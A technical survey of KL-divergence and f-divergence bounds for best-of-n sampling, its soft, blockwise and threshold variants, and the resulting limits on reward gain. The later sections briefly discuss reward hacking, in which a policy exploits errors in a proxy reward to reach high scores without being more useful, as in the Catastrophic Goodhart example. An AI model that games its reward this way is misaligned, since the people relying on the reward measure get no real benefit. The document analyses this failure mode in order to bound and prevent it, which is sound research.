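Beirami and colleagues also used a second set of prompts, which asked for German and French translations of either the sentence "I want to buy bread" or the long abstract of their paper. They ran these prompts with two rewards, the log-probability of the response and its negative length, which favours short answers. They present the results as graphs but don't discuss them in the text.

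The captions for both sets of prompts include an exact KL divergence curve, but the paper doesn't explain how it was computed. For a prompt like the one about France, a few answers may hold nearly all the probability, and one could list and rank them. The possible responses to a request for three health tips or a translated abstract are too numerous to list, so any "exact" curve for those prompts must be an approximation. On the low-entropy prompts, agreement with d_n(ε∞) is better evidence, because that bound must be very close to the true divergence once nε∞ is large.

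To show how much the estimates vary, the paper computes two tilted averages, (1/t) × log of the mean of exp(t × d_n), with t = −1 and t = 1, and treats them as low and high quantiles. When the variation is small, however, the distance between them is about the variance, not the standard deviation. Estimates with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats would produce a band only about 0.01 nats wide, so the band can make single runs look more reliable than they are.

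These experiments cover one model and eight hand-chosen prompts. The log-probability reward is also the most favourable setting for showing an improvement, since it is the worst case for the log n formula. A trained reward model could prefer a rare answer, but Beirami and colleagues didn't test one.

The derivation of d_n assumes that no two responses have the same reward. The length reward also violates this assumption, because different responses often have the same length.

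### What happens with ties

When many different responses earn the same reward, ε can be tiny even though the reward is common. The estimator then returns the log n formula's value. For the model whose programs pass their tests 30% of the time, every run at n = 16 gives an estimate of 1.84 nats, so more runs don't help. The true divergence with random tie-breaking is 1.18 nats.

The estimate is still an upper bound. A response's probability can't exceed the total probability of its reward group, so using the smaller number only makes d_n larger.

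A natural repair, which Beirami and colleagues don't propose, is to replace ε with the base policy's probability of getting the returned response's reward. In the example, this is 0.3 if the returned program passes and 0.7 if it fails. With exact group probabilities and random tie-breaking, the average at n = 16 would be:

| Pass rate | True KL, in nats | Average d_n with the response's own probability | Average d_n with its group's probability |
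|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.84 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.84 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 1.42 | 1.84 | 1.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 1.84 | 0.28 |

The above proof of the conjecture also works with reward groups in place of responses, so these averages are upper bounds too. They apply only when the sampler breaks ties at random. If it returns the shortest of the tied responses, the true divergence at a pass rate of 0.01 can be as high as 1.84 nats, far above the repaired estimate of 0.28.

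In practice, one has to estimate a group's probability from the share of base draws with that group's reward. These draws should come from batches other than the one the response was chosen from. That batch always contains the chosen response's reward, so for n = 16 the share is at least 1/16, even if the true probability is 0.01.

When a reward has only a few possible values, d_n is unnecessary, because one can estimate how often the base policy earns each score and put those frequencies into the exact sum for tied rewards. The repaired estimator is more useful when some scores are common and others are rare. For example, a program might give every failed answer zero while a reward model grades the rest on a fine scale. The estimator then treats the failures as one large group and uses each graded answer's own probability.

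## Bounds for soft, blockwise and threshold selection

The log n formula and the estimator d_n describe a sampler that always returns the highest-scoring of n complete responses. Other samplers choose among the n draws at random but favour high rewards, select a few tokens at a time during generation, or keep drawing until a response scores well enough. Each of these methods needs its own bound on the KL divergence from the base policy.

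### Soft best-of-n

Claudio Mayrink Verdun and colleagues introduced soft best-of-n in 2025. The sampler draws n responses from the base policy and scores them as usual. It then picks one at random, choosing draw i with probability

λ_i = exp(β r_i) / Σ exp(β r_j),

where r_i is the reward of draw i and the sum runs over all n draws. With β = 1 and four draws that score 0, 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%.

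The parameter β sets how strongly the choice favours high rewards. At β = 0 every draw in the batch is equally likely to be chosen, so the output is an ordinary draw from the base policy. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the highest reward in the batch, and the limit is plain best-of-n with ties broken at random.

If β stays fixed while n grows, the output distribution of soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy π_β, which weights each base probability by exp(β × reward) and is the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL constraint. Sampling from π_β directly is impractical because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible response. Soft best-of-n avoids this sum by approximating π_β with n draws.

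People usually soften the choice because reward models make mistakes. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, using up to 256 draws per prompt. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-n produced more harmful answers once n became large, and soft best-of-n reduced this effect. The result depends on the separate language model that judged harmfulness.

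### A bound from the range of the rewards

The same paper proves an upper bound on the divergence for rewards between 0 and 1. Phan and colleagues state it for rewards between 0 and R:

KL(π_(n,β) ‖ π_ref) ≤ log( n / (1 + (n−1) e^(−βR)) ),

where π_(n,β) is the soft best-of-n policy.

The bound follows from the maximum probability of selecting any one draw. A draw is most likely to be selected when it scores R and all the others score 0, which gives it a probability of 1/(1 + (n−1)e^(−βR)). Any of the n draws could produce a given response, so the response's probability under soft best-of-n is at most n times this maximum times its base probability. The log ratio of these two probabilities is therefore within the bound for every response, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

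As β grows, the exponential vanishes and the bound tends to log n. As n grows with β fixed, the bound tends to βR. At β = 0 the bound is zero, which is the exact KL divergence.

Between these extremes the bound can be far too high, because it depends only on the range of the rewards, not on how often the base policy earns each one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* first converts rewards to quantiles, so that the rewards of base draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For β = 5, the bound is then 2.68 nats at n = 16. As n grows, the bound rises towards 5 nats, but the sampler approaches the tilted policy, which is only 0.65 nats from the base policy.

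For plain best-of-n, the limit is only the crude ceiling log n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* acknowledges that this is looser than the log n formula and leaves a tighter bound to future work. A tighter one does follow from the Gumbel-max trick, a standard way of sampling from probabilities like λ_i, which the paper mentions as another motivation for soft best-of-n. The argument below is a consequence worked out here, not a published theorem:

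1. Add an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each draw's value of β × reward, then keep the draw with the largest total. This selects draw i with probability exactly λ_i.
2. Treat each response together with its random number as one composite draw. Soft best-of-n is then plain best-of-n on composite draws, with the total as the score.
3. The totals vary continuously, even when the rewards tie. The divergence for composite draws is therefore exactly log n − (n−1)/n.
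4. Discarding the random numbers leaves the responses. By the data-processing inequality, this cannot increase the divergence.

The log n formula is thus an upper bound on the divergence of soft best-of-n for every β and every reward function. The bound based on R is smaller only when selection is weak. At n = 16, it is below the formula's 1.84 nats only if βR is less than about 2.27.

### An estimator from the selection weights

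Phan and colleagues study an estimator that responds to the rewards the base policy actually earns. For one batch, or pool, of n draws it is

D = log n − H(λ),

where H(λ) = −Σ λ_i log λ_i is the entropy of the selection probabilities. When all the draws have the same reward, the entropy is log n and D is zero. When a single draw is certain to win, the entropy is zero and D is log n. For the four draws scoring 0, 1, 2 and 3 at β = 1, the entropy is 0.95 nats and D is 1.39 − 0.95 = 0.44.

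The calculation needs only β and the rewards, which the sampler already has. It doesn't use response probabilities, so it also works for a model whose interface returns only text. Statisticians have used the same quantity since at least 2008 to monitor importance sampling, a technique that reweights draws from one distribution to represent another. Soft best-of-n is a case of importance sampling that reweights draws from the base policy to represent the tilted policy.

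A single pool gives a noisy value, and the guarantees concern the mean of D over many pools. The fair coin is again small enough to work out by hand. Let the reward equal the output, 0 or 1, and let β = log 3, so that each 1 in a pool has three times the chance of each 0. With n = 2, half of all pools contain one of each. Their selection probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, which gives D = 0.131. The other pools contain two identical draws and give D = 0, so the mean is 0.065. The sampler returns 1 with probability 0.625, and its true divergence is 0.032 nats. The same calculation for larger n gives:

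| n | True KL of soft best-of-n, in nats | Mean of D | Bound based on R | Log n formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.065 | 0.405 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.077 | 0.103 | 0.693 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0.981 | 1.835 |
| No limit | 0.131 | 0.131 | 1.099 | unbounded |

In the last row, the true divergence and the mean of D both equal the divergence of the tilted policy, which returns 1 with probability 3/4.

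### Why the mean is an upper bound

Phan and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that the divergence of the soft best-of-n policy is at most the mean of D and at most the divergence of the tilted policy.

The data-processing inequality implies that the KL divergence of the soft best-of-n policy from the base policy is at most the mean of D. To see this, compare two procedures that each draw a pool of n responses from the base policy, select one, and record the pool and the selected index. The first selects index i with probability λ_i, and the second selects uniformly at random. The KL divergence between their records is the average of Σ λ_i log(nλ_i), which is the mean of D. The response selected by the first procedure follows the soft best-of-n policy, and the one selected by the second is an ordinary base draw. Keeping only the selected response can't increase the divergence, so the divergence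 between these two policies is at most the mean of D.

The bound from the tilted policy is harder to prove. Let t be the ratio of a response's probability under the tilted policy to its base probability, and h(t) the same ratio under soft best-of-n. Phan and colleagues show that h(t) increases with t, while h(t)/t decreases. The two ratios are therefore equal at some value c, and h(t) always lies between t and c, so soft best-of-n moves every ratio towards c. Both sets of ratios average 1 under the base policy, and each policy's KL divergence from the base policy is the base-policy average of the ratio times its logarithm. Because that function is convex, moving the ratios towards c without changing their mean cannot increase the average, so the divergence of soft best-of-n is at most that of the tilted policy.

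If no two responses have the same reward, the tilted policy's divergence tends to log(1/ε∞) as β grows. This limit equals the upper bound derived earlier for plain best-of-n.

### How far the mean can overshoot

The mean of D can exceed the tilted policy's divergence. In one example with eight outcomes, it reached about 0.603 nats at n = 6, while the tilted policy's divergence was about 0.559. Theorem 1 of Phan and colleagues limits the excess to less than log 2, or about 0.69 nats, for every n. The theorem requires the tilted policy's divergence to be finite, but the rewards can be unbounded.

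The proof gives each possible pool a new probability, equal to its old one multiplied by nλ_1, where λ_1 is the selection probability of the first draw. The divergence between the new and old distributions of pools is the mean of D. By the chain rule, it splits into two parts:

- The first draw, given the others, contributes at most the tilted policy's divergence. This uses the same argument about pulling ratios together.
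- The other n−1 draws contribute at most log(2n/(n+1)), which Phan and colleagues obtain by bounding the average square of their probability ratio.

Since 2n/(n+1) is below 2, the excess is below log 2. The intermediate bound, log(2n/(n+1)), is tighter when n is small, at 0.29 nats for n = 2 and 0.47 for n = 4.

The proof bounds two parts separately, and their worst cases may never occur together, so Phan and colleagues searched for the largest excess that actually occurs. Among pairs of two-outcome distributions, the largest excess was about 0.084 nats. That case is equivalent to a pass-or-fail checker with a pass rate of about 8% and βR near 21, which is almost plain best-of-n. Targets with heavier tails than the base distribution produced no positive excess. The largest excess overall, about 0.142 nats at n = 320, came from a base distribution that placed only 1% of its probability on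 a component matching the target and the rest on two distant bumps.

Another search over a million random pairs of distributions with 256 outcomes found nothing substantially larger. Phan and colleagues suggest that the true maximum may be near 0.15. This is a conjecture based on a search. Both the two-outcome maximum and the 0.142 case lay at the edge of the parameter ranges they tried, though extending those ranges raised the excess only slightly, and it seemed to level off.

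### A matching lower bound

An upper bound alone doesn't show how far it is from the truth, so Phan and colleagues add an estimator that approaches the divergence from below. It estimates the missing probability ratio directly:

1. Run soft best-of-n once and record the response y that it returns.
2. Draw n−1 fresh responses from the base policy and compute the probability that y would win against them.
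3. Repeat step 2 with M independent sets of fresh draws. Average the M probabilities, multiply by n and take the logarithm.
4. Repeat everything for B returned responses and average the logarithms. If the result is negative, replace it with zero.

The estimate of the ratio is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average, because the mean of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the mean. This bias disappears as M grows, and the remaining noise disappears as B grows. Replacing negative averages with zero can raise the result slightly when B is small, so the lower bound is guaranteed only for the average before that step.

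Each returned response requires many draws, n for its own pool and M(n−1) for the comparisons. Phan and colleagues compared the two estimators with equal numbers of draws, using two 1,000-outcome distributions with a divergence of 1.994 nats. At n = 64, the soft best-of-n divergence was about 1.895 and the mean of D about 1.969. The lower estimator varied much more between repetitions. It usually varied least with M = 1, because for the same number of draws, more returned responses reduced the variation more than extra comparisons did.

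### Tests on small distributions

The main test of the bounds uses eight possible outcomes, few enough to compute the soft best-of-n policy exactly by listing every combination of draws. Phan and colleagues kept the base policy fixed and tried four reward functions, ranging from one that favours common outcomes to one that favours rare ones. They estimated the mean of D from 50,000 pools in each setting.

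The mean stayed close to the exact divergence for all four reward functions. The bound based on R was the same for all four because they had the same range. In one setting with βR = 12, this bound tended to 12 nats as n grew. A divergence that large is possible only if some outcome has a base probability of at most about six in a million.

Fifty thousand pools are too many for everyday use, so a second test measured how many are enough. It used Gaussian distributions on a grid of 1,000 points, with tilted policies at several distances from the base. Averages over 16 pools generally stayed above the true divergence, and averages over 64 were very close to the mean of D. The uncertainty grew as the tilted policy's divergence rose from 1 to 4 nats, but had shrunk by 12 nats.

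Phan and colleagues explain this pattern with a bound on the variance. If D always lies between 0 and C and has mean m, its variance is at most m(C−m), which is largest when m = C/2. For n = 64, C is at most log 64 = 4.16, so the standard error for 64 pools is at most 0.26 nats. An error that large would matter if the divergence were only about 1 nat.

The theorems apply to language models, but the evidence that 16 or 64 pools are enough comes entirely from tests on artificial distributions. A reward model that gives an exceptionally high score to one response in 10,000 could cause the same problem as in the five-response example, where a small number of runs usually misses the response that matters.

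### Plain best-of-n and the number of ties

Letting β grow turns the estimator into a bound for plain best-of-n. Let T be the number of draws in a pool that share the highest reward. Each has selection probability 1/T and the rest have probability zero, so the entropy is log T. Therefore, with random choice among ties,

KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) ≤ log n − (mean of log T).

Phan and colleagues note that plain best-of-n is a limiting case of their framework but don't write out this expression, which is derived here from their theorem. To use it, one counts the ties in each pool, takes logarithms and averages.

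If no two draws ever share a reward, T is always 1 and the bound is log n. This is looser than the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which requires no draws. Ties lower the bound, and it becomes tighter than the formula once the mean of log T exceeds (n−1)/n. For large n, this requires the geometric mean of T, the number of tied draws, to exceed about 2.7.

For a pass-or-fail checker and n = 16, where the log n formula gives 1.84 nats, the values are:

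| Pass rate | True KL, in nats | log 16 − mean of log T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 1.42 | 1.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

The bound is tight when passes are common and loose at a pass rate of 0.1, where a winning batch often contains only one or two passes. At a pass rate of 0.01, all 16 samples in most batches fail and therefore tie, so T is 16 and log T cancels log n. The estimator d_n with group probabilities is tighter at these low pass rates, giving 1.45 nats at 0.1 and 0.28 at 0.01. But it requires a separate estimate of how often the base policy earns each reward, while the tie count comes from the batch itself.

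Repeated draws of one response also count as ties, so the bound can fall below log n even when every response has a unique reward. For the fair coin at n = 16, the bound is 0.73 nats and the true divergence is 0.69. Long responses scored on a fine scale seldom repeat or tie, and the log n formula remains the better bound for them.

With soft best-of-n, a researcher can use the smaller of the log n formula and the mean of D. The formula is usually smaller when β is large and rewards are nearly unique. The mean of D usually is when β is small or many draws have similar rewards.

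### Selecting block by block

A sampler can also apply best-of-n before the response is finished. In blockwise best-of-n, which Mudgal and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model generates n continuations of B tokens each. The sampler appends the highest-scoring one to the text and repeats this until the model produces its end-of-text token.

This requires a reward function that can score unfinished text. Mudgal and colleagues argue that the score should predict the reward of the complete response. A poor score for partial text makes the selection less useful but doesn't affect the divergence bound.

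Theorem B.1 of Beirami and colleagues states that the divergence of the blockwise policy from the base policy is at most

(expected number of blocks) × (log n − (n−1)/n).

The expectation is over responses from the blockwise policy, and an incomplete final block counts as a whole one. By the chain rule, a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, each given the text before it, so its log ratio is the sum of the blocks' log ratios. Given the earlier text, choosing the next block is ordinary best-of-n sampling with that text as the prompt. The log n formula bounds the divergence for any prompt, so each block adds at most that much.

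Suppose every response has 128 tokens and n = 4. The sampler then generates 512 tokens regardless of the block length, but the bound changes greatly:

| Tokens per block | Blocks | Bound on KL, in nats | n at which the formula gives the same value for whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 32 | 4 | 2.55 | about 34 |
| 16 | 8 | 5.09 | about 441 |
| 1 | 128 | 81.4 | more than 10^35 |

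With 4 candidates per 16-token block, the bound is about the same as for whole-response selection with n = 441, which would require generating 56,448 tokens. Beirami and colleagues say that blockwise selection generally reaches a similar balance of reward and divergence with one-tenth the n. The table compares only divergence, so it doesn't show that choosing from 4 candidates per block gives as much reward as choosing from 441 complete responses.

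A sampler that chooses among 4 continuations in each of 8 blocks commits to one continuation before seeing what would have followed the others, so it never compares all 4^8, or 65,536, possible combinations. The log n formula would give 10.1 nats for choosing among that many complete responses, about twice the blockwise bound. The blockwise bound is lower because it deducts 0.75 nats for every block, or 6 nats in total, instead of deducting almost 1 nat once.

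The blockwise bound overstates the divergence for the same reasons as the original formula, and the problem is worse for short blocks because the next token is often nearly certain, while a 128-token answer rarely repeats. If the highest-scoring continuation has a base probability of 0.9, that block can add at most log(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats, not the 0.636 that the formula gives at n = 4. With four such blocks out of eight, the bound falls from 5.09 nats to 2.97. Beirami and colleagues don't work out corrections of this kind, but they are valid because the chain rule can be applied with any valid bound for each block.

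A score that favours long answers makes the blockwise policy write more blocks, which raises the bound even if n and the block length stay the same. A researcher should therefore count the blocks in the selected responses, not in responses from the base policy. Multiplying the average count by log n − (n−1)/n gives an estimate of the bound.

### Sampling until a response passes a threshold

A sampler can use a reward threshold instead of a fixed number of draws. In this method, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, the model generates responses to the same prompt until one scores at or above the threshold, and the sampler returns that response.

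If a base draw meets the threshold with probability w, selection makes every response that meets it 1/w times as likely, so the divergence is exactly log(1/w). OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law gives the same result for any chosen subset of responses. But w is usually unknown and varies from prompt to prompt.

The number of draws provides an estimate, since the sampler needs 1/w draws on average. Taking the logarithm of the observed number gives a value that is too low on average, by as much as 0.58 nats when w is small. Beirami and colleagues found a simple estimator without this bias. If k draws fail before the first one passes, the estimate is the harmonic number

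H_k = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k,

with H_0 = 0. A response that passes at once gives 0, one failure gives 1, two failures give 1.5, and ten give 2.93.

Theorem 6.3 states that the average of this estimate is exactly log(1/w). The proof is short:

1. For x between 0 and 1, −log(1−x) = x + x²/2 + x³/3 + …, and 1/(1−x) = 1 + x + x² + ….
2. Multiply the two series. The coefficient of x^k in the product is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, so −log(1−x)/(1−x) = Σ H_k x^k.
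3. Set x = 1−w and multiply both sides by w. This gives log(1/w) = Σ H_k (1−w)^k w.
4. The probability of exactly k failures followed by a pass is (1−w)^k w. The sum is therefore the average of H_k.

Unbiasedness is especially useful when an evaluation has many prompts, because one run per prompt is then enough to estimate the average divergence, even if w is 0.5 for some prompts and 0.001 for others.

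A single estimate is noisy, but its variance is at most π²/6, however small w is. This bound isn't in the paper, but it follows from a standard series for squared harmonic numbers. The standard deviation is therefore at most 1.28 nats, and about 165 runs on one prompt bring the standard error down to 0.1. At w = 0.01, those runs would take about 16,500 draws. By comparison, the worst-case standard deviation of d_n grows with log n.

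Both the exact divergence and the estimator assume that the sampler continues until a draw passes. Real systems usually limit the number of draws. If a sampler stops after 16 failures and returns one of them, its output has the same distribution as best-of-16 with a pass-or-fail checker. At w = 0.01 the divergence is then 0.27 nats instead of 4.61. If it returns no answer when all 16 draws fail, the answers it does return still have a divergence of exactly log(1/w). But averaging the harmonic estimate over only the successful runs gives a value that is too low, because the limit removes the runs with the most failures.

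## Other divergences and limits on reward gain

The log n formula and the estimators that improve on it all concern KL divergence, which averages a log probability ratio over the responses users receive. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely therefore adds only about ten times as much to the average, each time it appears, as one that has become twice as likely. Other divergences weight such changes differently, and some grow much faster than log n.

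### One integral for every divergence

Mroueh extends the data-processing proof of the KL bound to a whole family, the f-divergences. Each has a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and takes the form

D_f(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) × f( π^(n)(y) / π_ref(y) ).

KL divergence is the case f(x) = x log x. As in the KL proof, the divergence between the two policies is at most that between the winning quantile, whose density is n v^(n−1), and a uniform base quantile:

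D_f(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) ≤ ∫ f( n v^(n−1) ) dv, with v running from 0 to 1.

The two sides are equal when rewards are continuous. For the chi-squared divergence, f(x) = (x−1)², and expanding the square gives

∫ ( n² v^(2n−2) − 2n v^(n−1) + 1 ) dv = n²/(2n−1) − 2 + 1 = (n−1)²/(2n−1).

For KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π^(n)), the function is f(x) = −log x. The integral of log v from 0 to 1 is −1, so

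−log n − (n−1) ∫ log v dv = n − 1 − log n.

Rényi divergences need one extra step. The divergence of order α is

D_α(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α−1) × log Σ P(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α),

and the same substitution turns the sum into ∫ n^α v^(α(n−1)) dv, which is n^α / (α(n−1)+1). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α−1 gives the bound for any order other than 1.

| Divergence of best-of-n from the base policy | Upper bound | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 1000 |
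|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) × (n−1)/n | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.992 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2(√n − 1)²/(n+1) | 0.40 | 1.06 | 1.87 |
| Rényi, order 1/2 | 2 log( (n+1)/(2√n) ) | 0.45 | 1.51 | 5.52 |
| KL (Rényi, order 1) | log n − (n−1)/n | 0.64 | 1.84 | 5.91 |
| Rényi, order 2 | log( n²/(2n−1) ) | 0.83 | 2.11 | 6.22 |
| Rényi, infinite order | log n | 1.39 | 2.77 | 6.91 |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 1.29 | 7.26 | 499 |
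| KL, opposite direction | n − 1 − log n | 1.61 | 12.2 | 992 |

Between n = 16 and n = 1000, the KL bound roughly triples, while the chi-squared bound grows 69-fold and the bound on the KL divergence in the opposite direction grows 81-fold.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one set of responses. With continuous rewards and n = 16, the difference is largest for the set of responses above the 0.83 quantile of base reward, which make up 17% of base draws and 95% of best-of-16 outputs. Total variation cannot exceed 1 and is already close to that limit at n = 1000, so it barely increases between n = 1000 and n = 10,000.

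Squared Hellinger divergence measures how little the two distributions overlap. It is 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies with no response in common. Some papers, including *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), halve it, so published values can differ by a factor of two.

An appendix to *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that chi-squared divergence is the variance of the probability ratio over base draws. Adding 1 to it gives the average ratio over returned responses, which is 8.3 at n = 16 and about n/2 for large n. Because chi-squared averages the ratio while KL divergence averages its logarithm, chi-squared is much more sensitive to responses that have become far more common.

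The KL divergence in the opposite direction averages over draws from the base model, so it mainly reflects what selection removes. It gives a response from the middle of the ranking the same weight as any other base draw, although such a response adds almost nothing to the usual KL divergence.

The Rényi divergence of order 1 is the KL divergence, and order 2 gives the logarithm of 1 plus chi-squared. The value never falls as the order rises. At infinite order, it is the logarithm of the largest ratio between a response's probability under best-of-n and its probability under the base model. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so this divergence is at most log n.

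All these bounds can be far too high for a real model, for the same reason as the log n formula. For the fair coin at n = 1000, the chi-squared divergence is 1, while its bound is 499, and total variation is 0.5. The opposite KL divergence is 346 nats, about a third of its bound. Unlike the other divergences, it grows without limit as n increases, because each additional draw halves the chance that best-of-n returns the worse output, while the base model still returns it half the time.

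### The √KL limit on reward gain

KL divergence also limits how much reward a policy can gain, meaning its average reward minus the base policy's. The limit requires high and low rewards to be sufficiently rare under the base policy. Let r be the reward of a base draw and μ its mean. The reward is sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ² if, for every real number λ,

log E[ exp( λ(r − μ) ) ] ≤ λ²σ²/2,

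where E denotes an average over base draws. A normal distribution with variance σ² meets this condition with equality. Rewards between 0 and b always meet it with σ² = b²/4. Mroueh shows that, under this condition, any policy π with finite KL divergence satisfies

gain ≤ √( 2σ² KL(π ‖ π_ref) ).

The proof has three steps:

1. Take any function h of the response and reweight the base policy by exp(h). The KL divergence of π from the reweighted policy is KL(π ‖ π_ref), minus the average of h under π, plus log E[exp(h)]. No KL divergence is negative, so the average of h under π is at most KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E[exp(h)].
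2. Set h = λ(r − μ) with λ > 0. The average of h under π is then λ times the gain, and the tail condition limits the logarithm to λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ gives gain ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.
3. Choose λ to make the right-hand side as small as possible. The minimum is at λ = √(2 KL)/σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to √(2σ² KL).

The limit also holds for averages over prompts, as long as σ² is large enough for every prompt.

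Standard normal rewards, with mean 0 and σ² = 1, show how tight it can be. The gain of best-of-n sampling is then the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers:

| n | Actual gain | Limit from log n − (n−1)/n | Limit from the ceiling log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.35 |
| 1000 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.72 |

Weighting the base policy by exp(β × reward) reaches the limit exactly in this case. It moves the normal distribution of rewards up by β without changing its spread, which gives a gain of β at a divergence of β²/2. At the same divergence, best-of-n sampling achieves 92% of that gain for n = 16 and 94% for n = 1000. Mroueh emphasises that a better alignment algorithm cannot exceed the limit, because the limit depends only on the base policy's reward distribution and the divergence.

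### Why the true divergence matters here

If the formula overstates the divergence, it also overstates the possible gain. For example, if the fair coin's reward equals its output, 0 or 1, the variance factor is 1/4. The average reward starts at 0.5, so the gain cannot exceed 0.5.

| n | Actual gain | Limit from the true KL | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
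| 16 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| 1000 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.72 |

The true divergence gives a useful limit on reward gain for every n. At n = 4, the formula's limit is already above the largest possible gain, and it continues to rise even though the sampler's reward can barely increase further.

For a checker with a pass rate of 0.01, best-of-16 sampling raises the pass rate by 0.14. The upper bound on this increase is 0.37 when computed from the true divergence and 0.96 when computed from the formula. Even the 0.37 bound is loose, because it uses σ² = 1/4, which covers any reward between 0 and 1 regardless of the pass rate.

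Averages over prompts have the same problem. In the earlier mixture of factual and open-ended questions, the true average divergence at n = 16 was 0.970 nats, while the formula gives 1.835. If every prompt has a variance factor of 1, using the true average lowers the limit on the average gain from 1.92 to 1.39.

### Rewards with heavier tails

The limit can fail if high rewards are more common than the sub-Gaussian condition allows. Suppose the base policy's rewards have an exponential distribution with variance 1. Best-of-16 sampling then raises the mean reward by 2.38 and best-of-1000 raises it by 6.49, well above the √(2 KL) limits of 1.92 and 3.44.

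Exponential rewards meet a weaker tail condition, called sub-gamma, whose right-hand side is λ²σ²/(2(1−cλ)) for λ between 0 and 1/c. The limit on reward gain becomes √(2σ² KL) + c × KL, which is 3.75 for n = 16 and 9.35 for n = 1000 when σ² = c = 1.

For still heavier tails, KL divergence doesn't limit the gain at all. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a policy close to the base policy in KL divergence can then get an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful. Suppose the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. A second policy copies the base policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise returns a response with a reward above one million. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most 0.001 × log(10^18), or about 0.04 nats, but its average reward is about 1,500 higher.

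*Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that such policies are only one family among those that earn high rewards, so training may not find them. A bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents the failure. Many reward models have no built-in bound because their last layer can output any number. For a fixed prompt with finitely many responses, the rewards have a maximum and the variance factor is finite, but that factor may be too large for the limit on reward gain to be useful.

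Best-of-n sampling cannot produce the second policy in this example with any practical n, because it makes no response more than n times as likely. Chi-squared divergence gives a limit that works here. The gain equals the base-policy average of (ratio − 1) × (r − μ), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

gain ≤ (standard deviation of base rewards) × √(chi-squared divergence).

This limit requires only that the reward have finite variance. For the heavy-tailed rewards above, it limits the gain at n = 1000 to 19.4, and the actual gain is 12.0. For standard normal rewards, it is 22.3, which is much weaker than the √KL limit of 3.44.

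*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proposes a similar remedy for reinforcement learning. It replaces the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence of order above 1 and proves that any fixed amount of this divergence limits the gain when rewards have sub-Weibull tails. Sub-Weibull tails can be heavier than exponential tails, but not as heavy as those in the example with 1/t³.

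Some experimental evidence supports stronger penalties. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) trained policies in five environments and compared penalties meant to prevent reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward by exploiting its errors. After the strength of each penalty was tuned, the chi-squared penalty often led to a higher true reward than the KL penalty. The KL penalty grows linearly with the log ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially. The experiments used trained policies, so they don't show how best-of-n sampling would behave.

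### A limit that uses the policy's own rewards

Mroueh also derives a version for cases where the tails of both reward distributions are known. Let σ_ref² be the variance factor of rewards under the base policy and σ_π² the variance factor under π. For every order α between 0 and 1,

gain ≤ √( 2 × ( (1−α)σ_π² + ασ_ref² ) × D_α(π ‖ π_ref) / α ).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the √KL limit. As α approaches 0, it becomes √( 2σ_π² KL(π_ref ‖ π) ), which swaps the arguments of the KL divergence and uses the policy's own variance factor. Every order α gives a valid limit, so one can take the smallest.

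The new limit helps when a policy's rewards fall in a narrow range. Suppose base rewards are standard normal and a trained policy's rewards are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, so the actual gain is 1. The KL divergence is 2.31 nats, which gives a √KL limit of 2.15. The opposite divergence is 97 nats, but the variance factor is only 0.01, so the new limit is 1.39.

For best-of-n sampling with standard normal rewards, the refinement gives no improvement. Selection removes low rewards but makes the highest ones up to n times as likely, so the upper tail of the reward distribution still requires a variance factor of at least 1. At n = 16, order 1/2 gives a limit of 2.46, which is looser than the 1.92 from the usual KL divergence.

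Mroueh's 2024 paper includes no experiments and relies on reward curves that others measured. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version by Mroueh and Nitsure lists the same main results and mentions no experiments. ML Anthology, an online catalogue of machine-learning papers, lists a 2025 version by both authors in the journal TMLR.

### From a proxy reward to the true one

The limits so far apply to the reward used for selection, which is only a proxy for what people want. To transfer them to the true reward, Mroueh assumes that the two rewards never differ by more than ε on any response. Moving from the base policy to the best-of-n policy then changes the average error by at most 2ε times their total variation. The true gain is therefore at most

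√( 2σ² (log n − (n−1)/n) ) + 2ε × n^(−1/(n−1)) × (n−1)/n.

The same argument shows that the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus the error term. If proxy rewards are standard normal and ε = 0.5, the true gain is at least 0.99 at n = 16 and at least 2.25 at n = 1000. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the error term is at most 2ε for any n.

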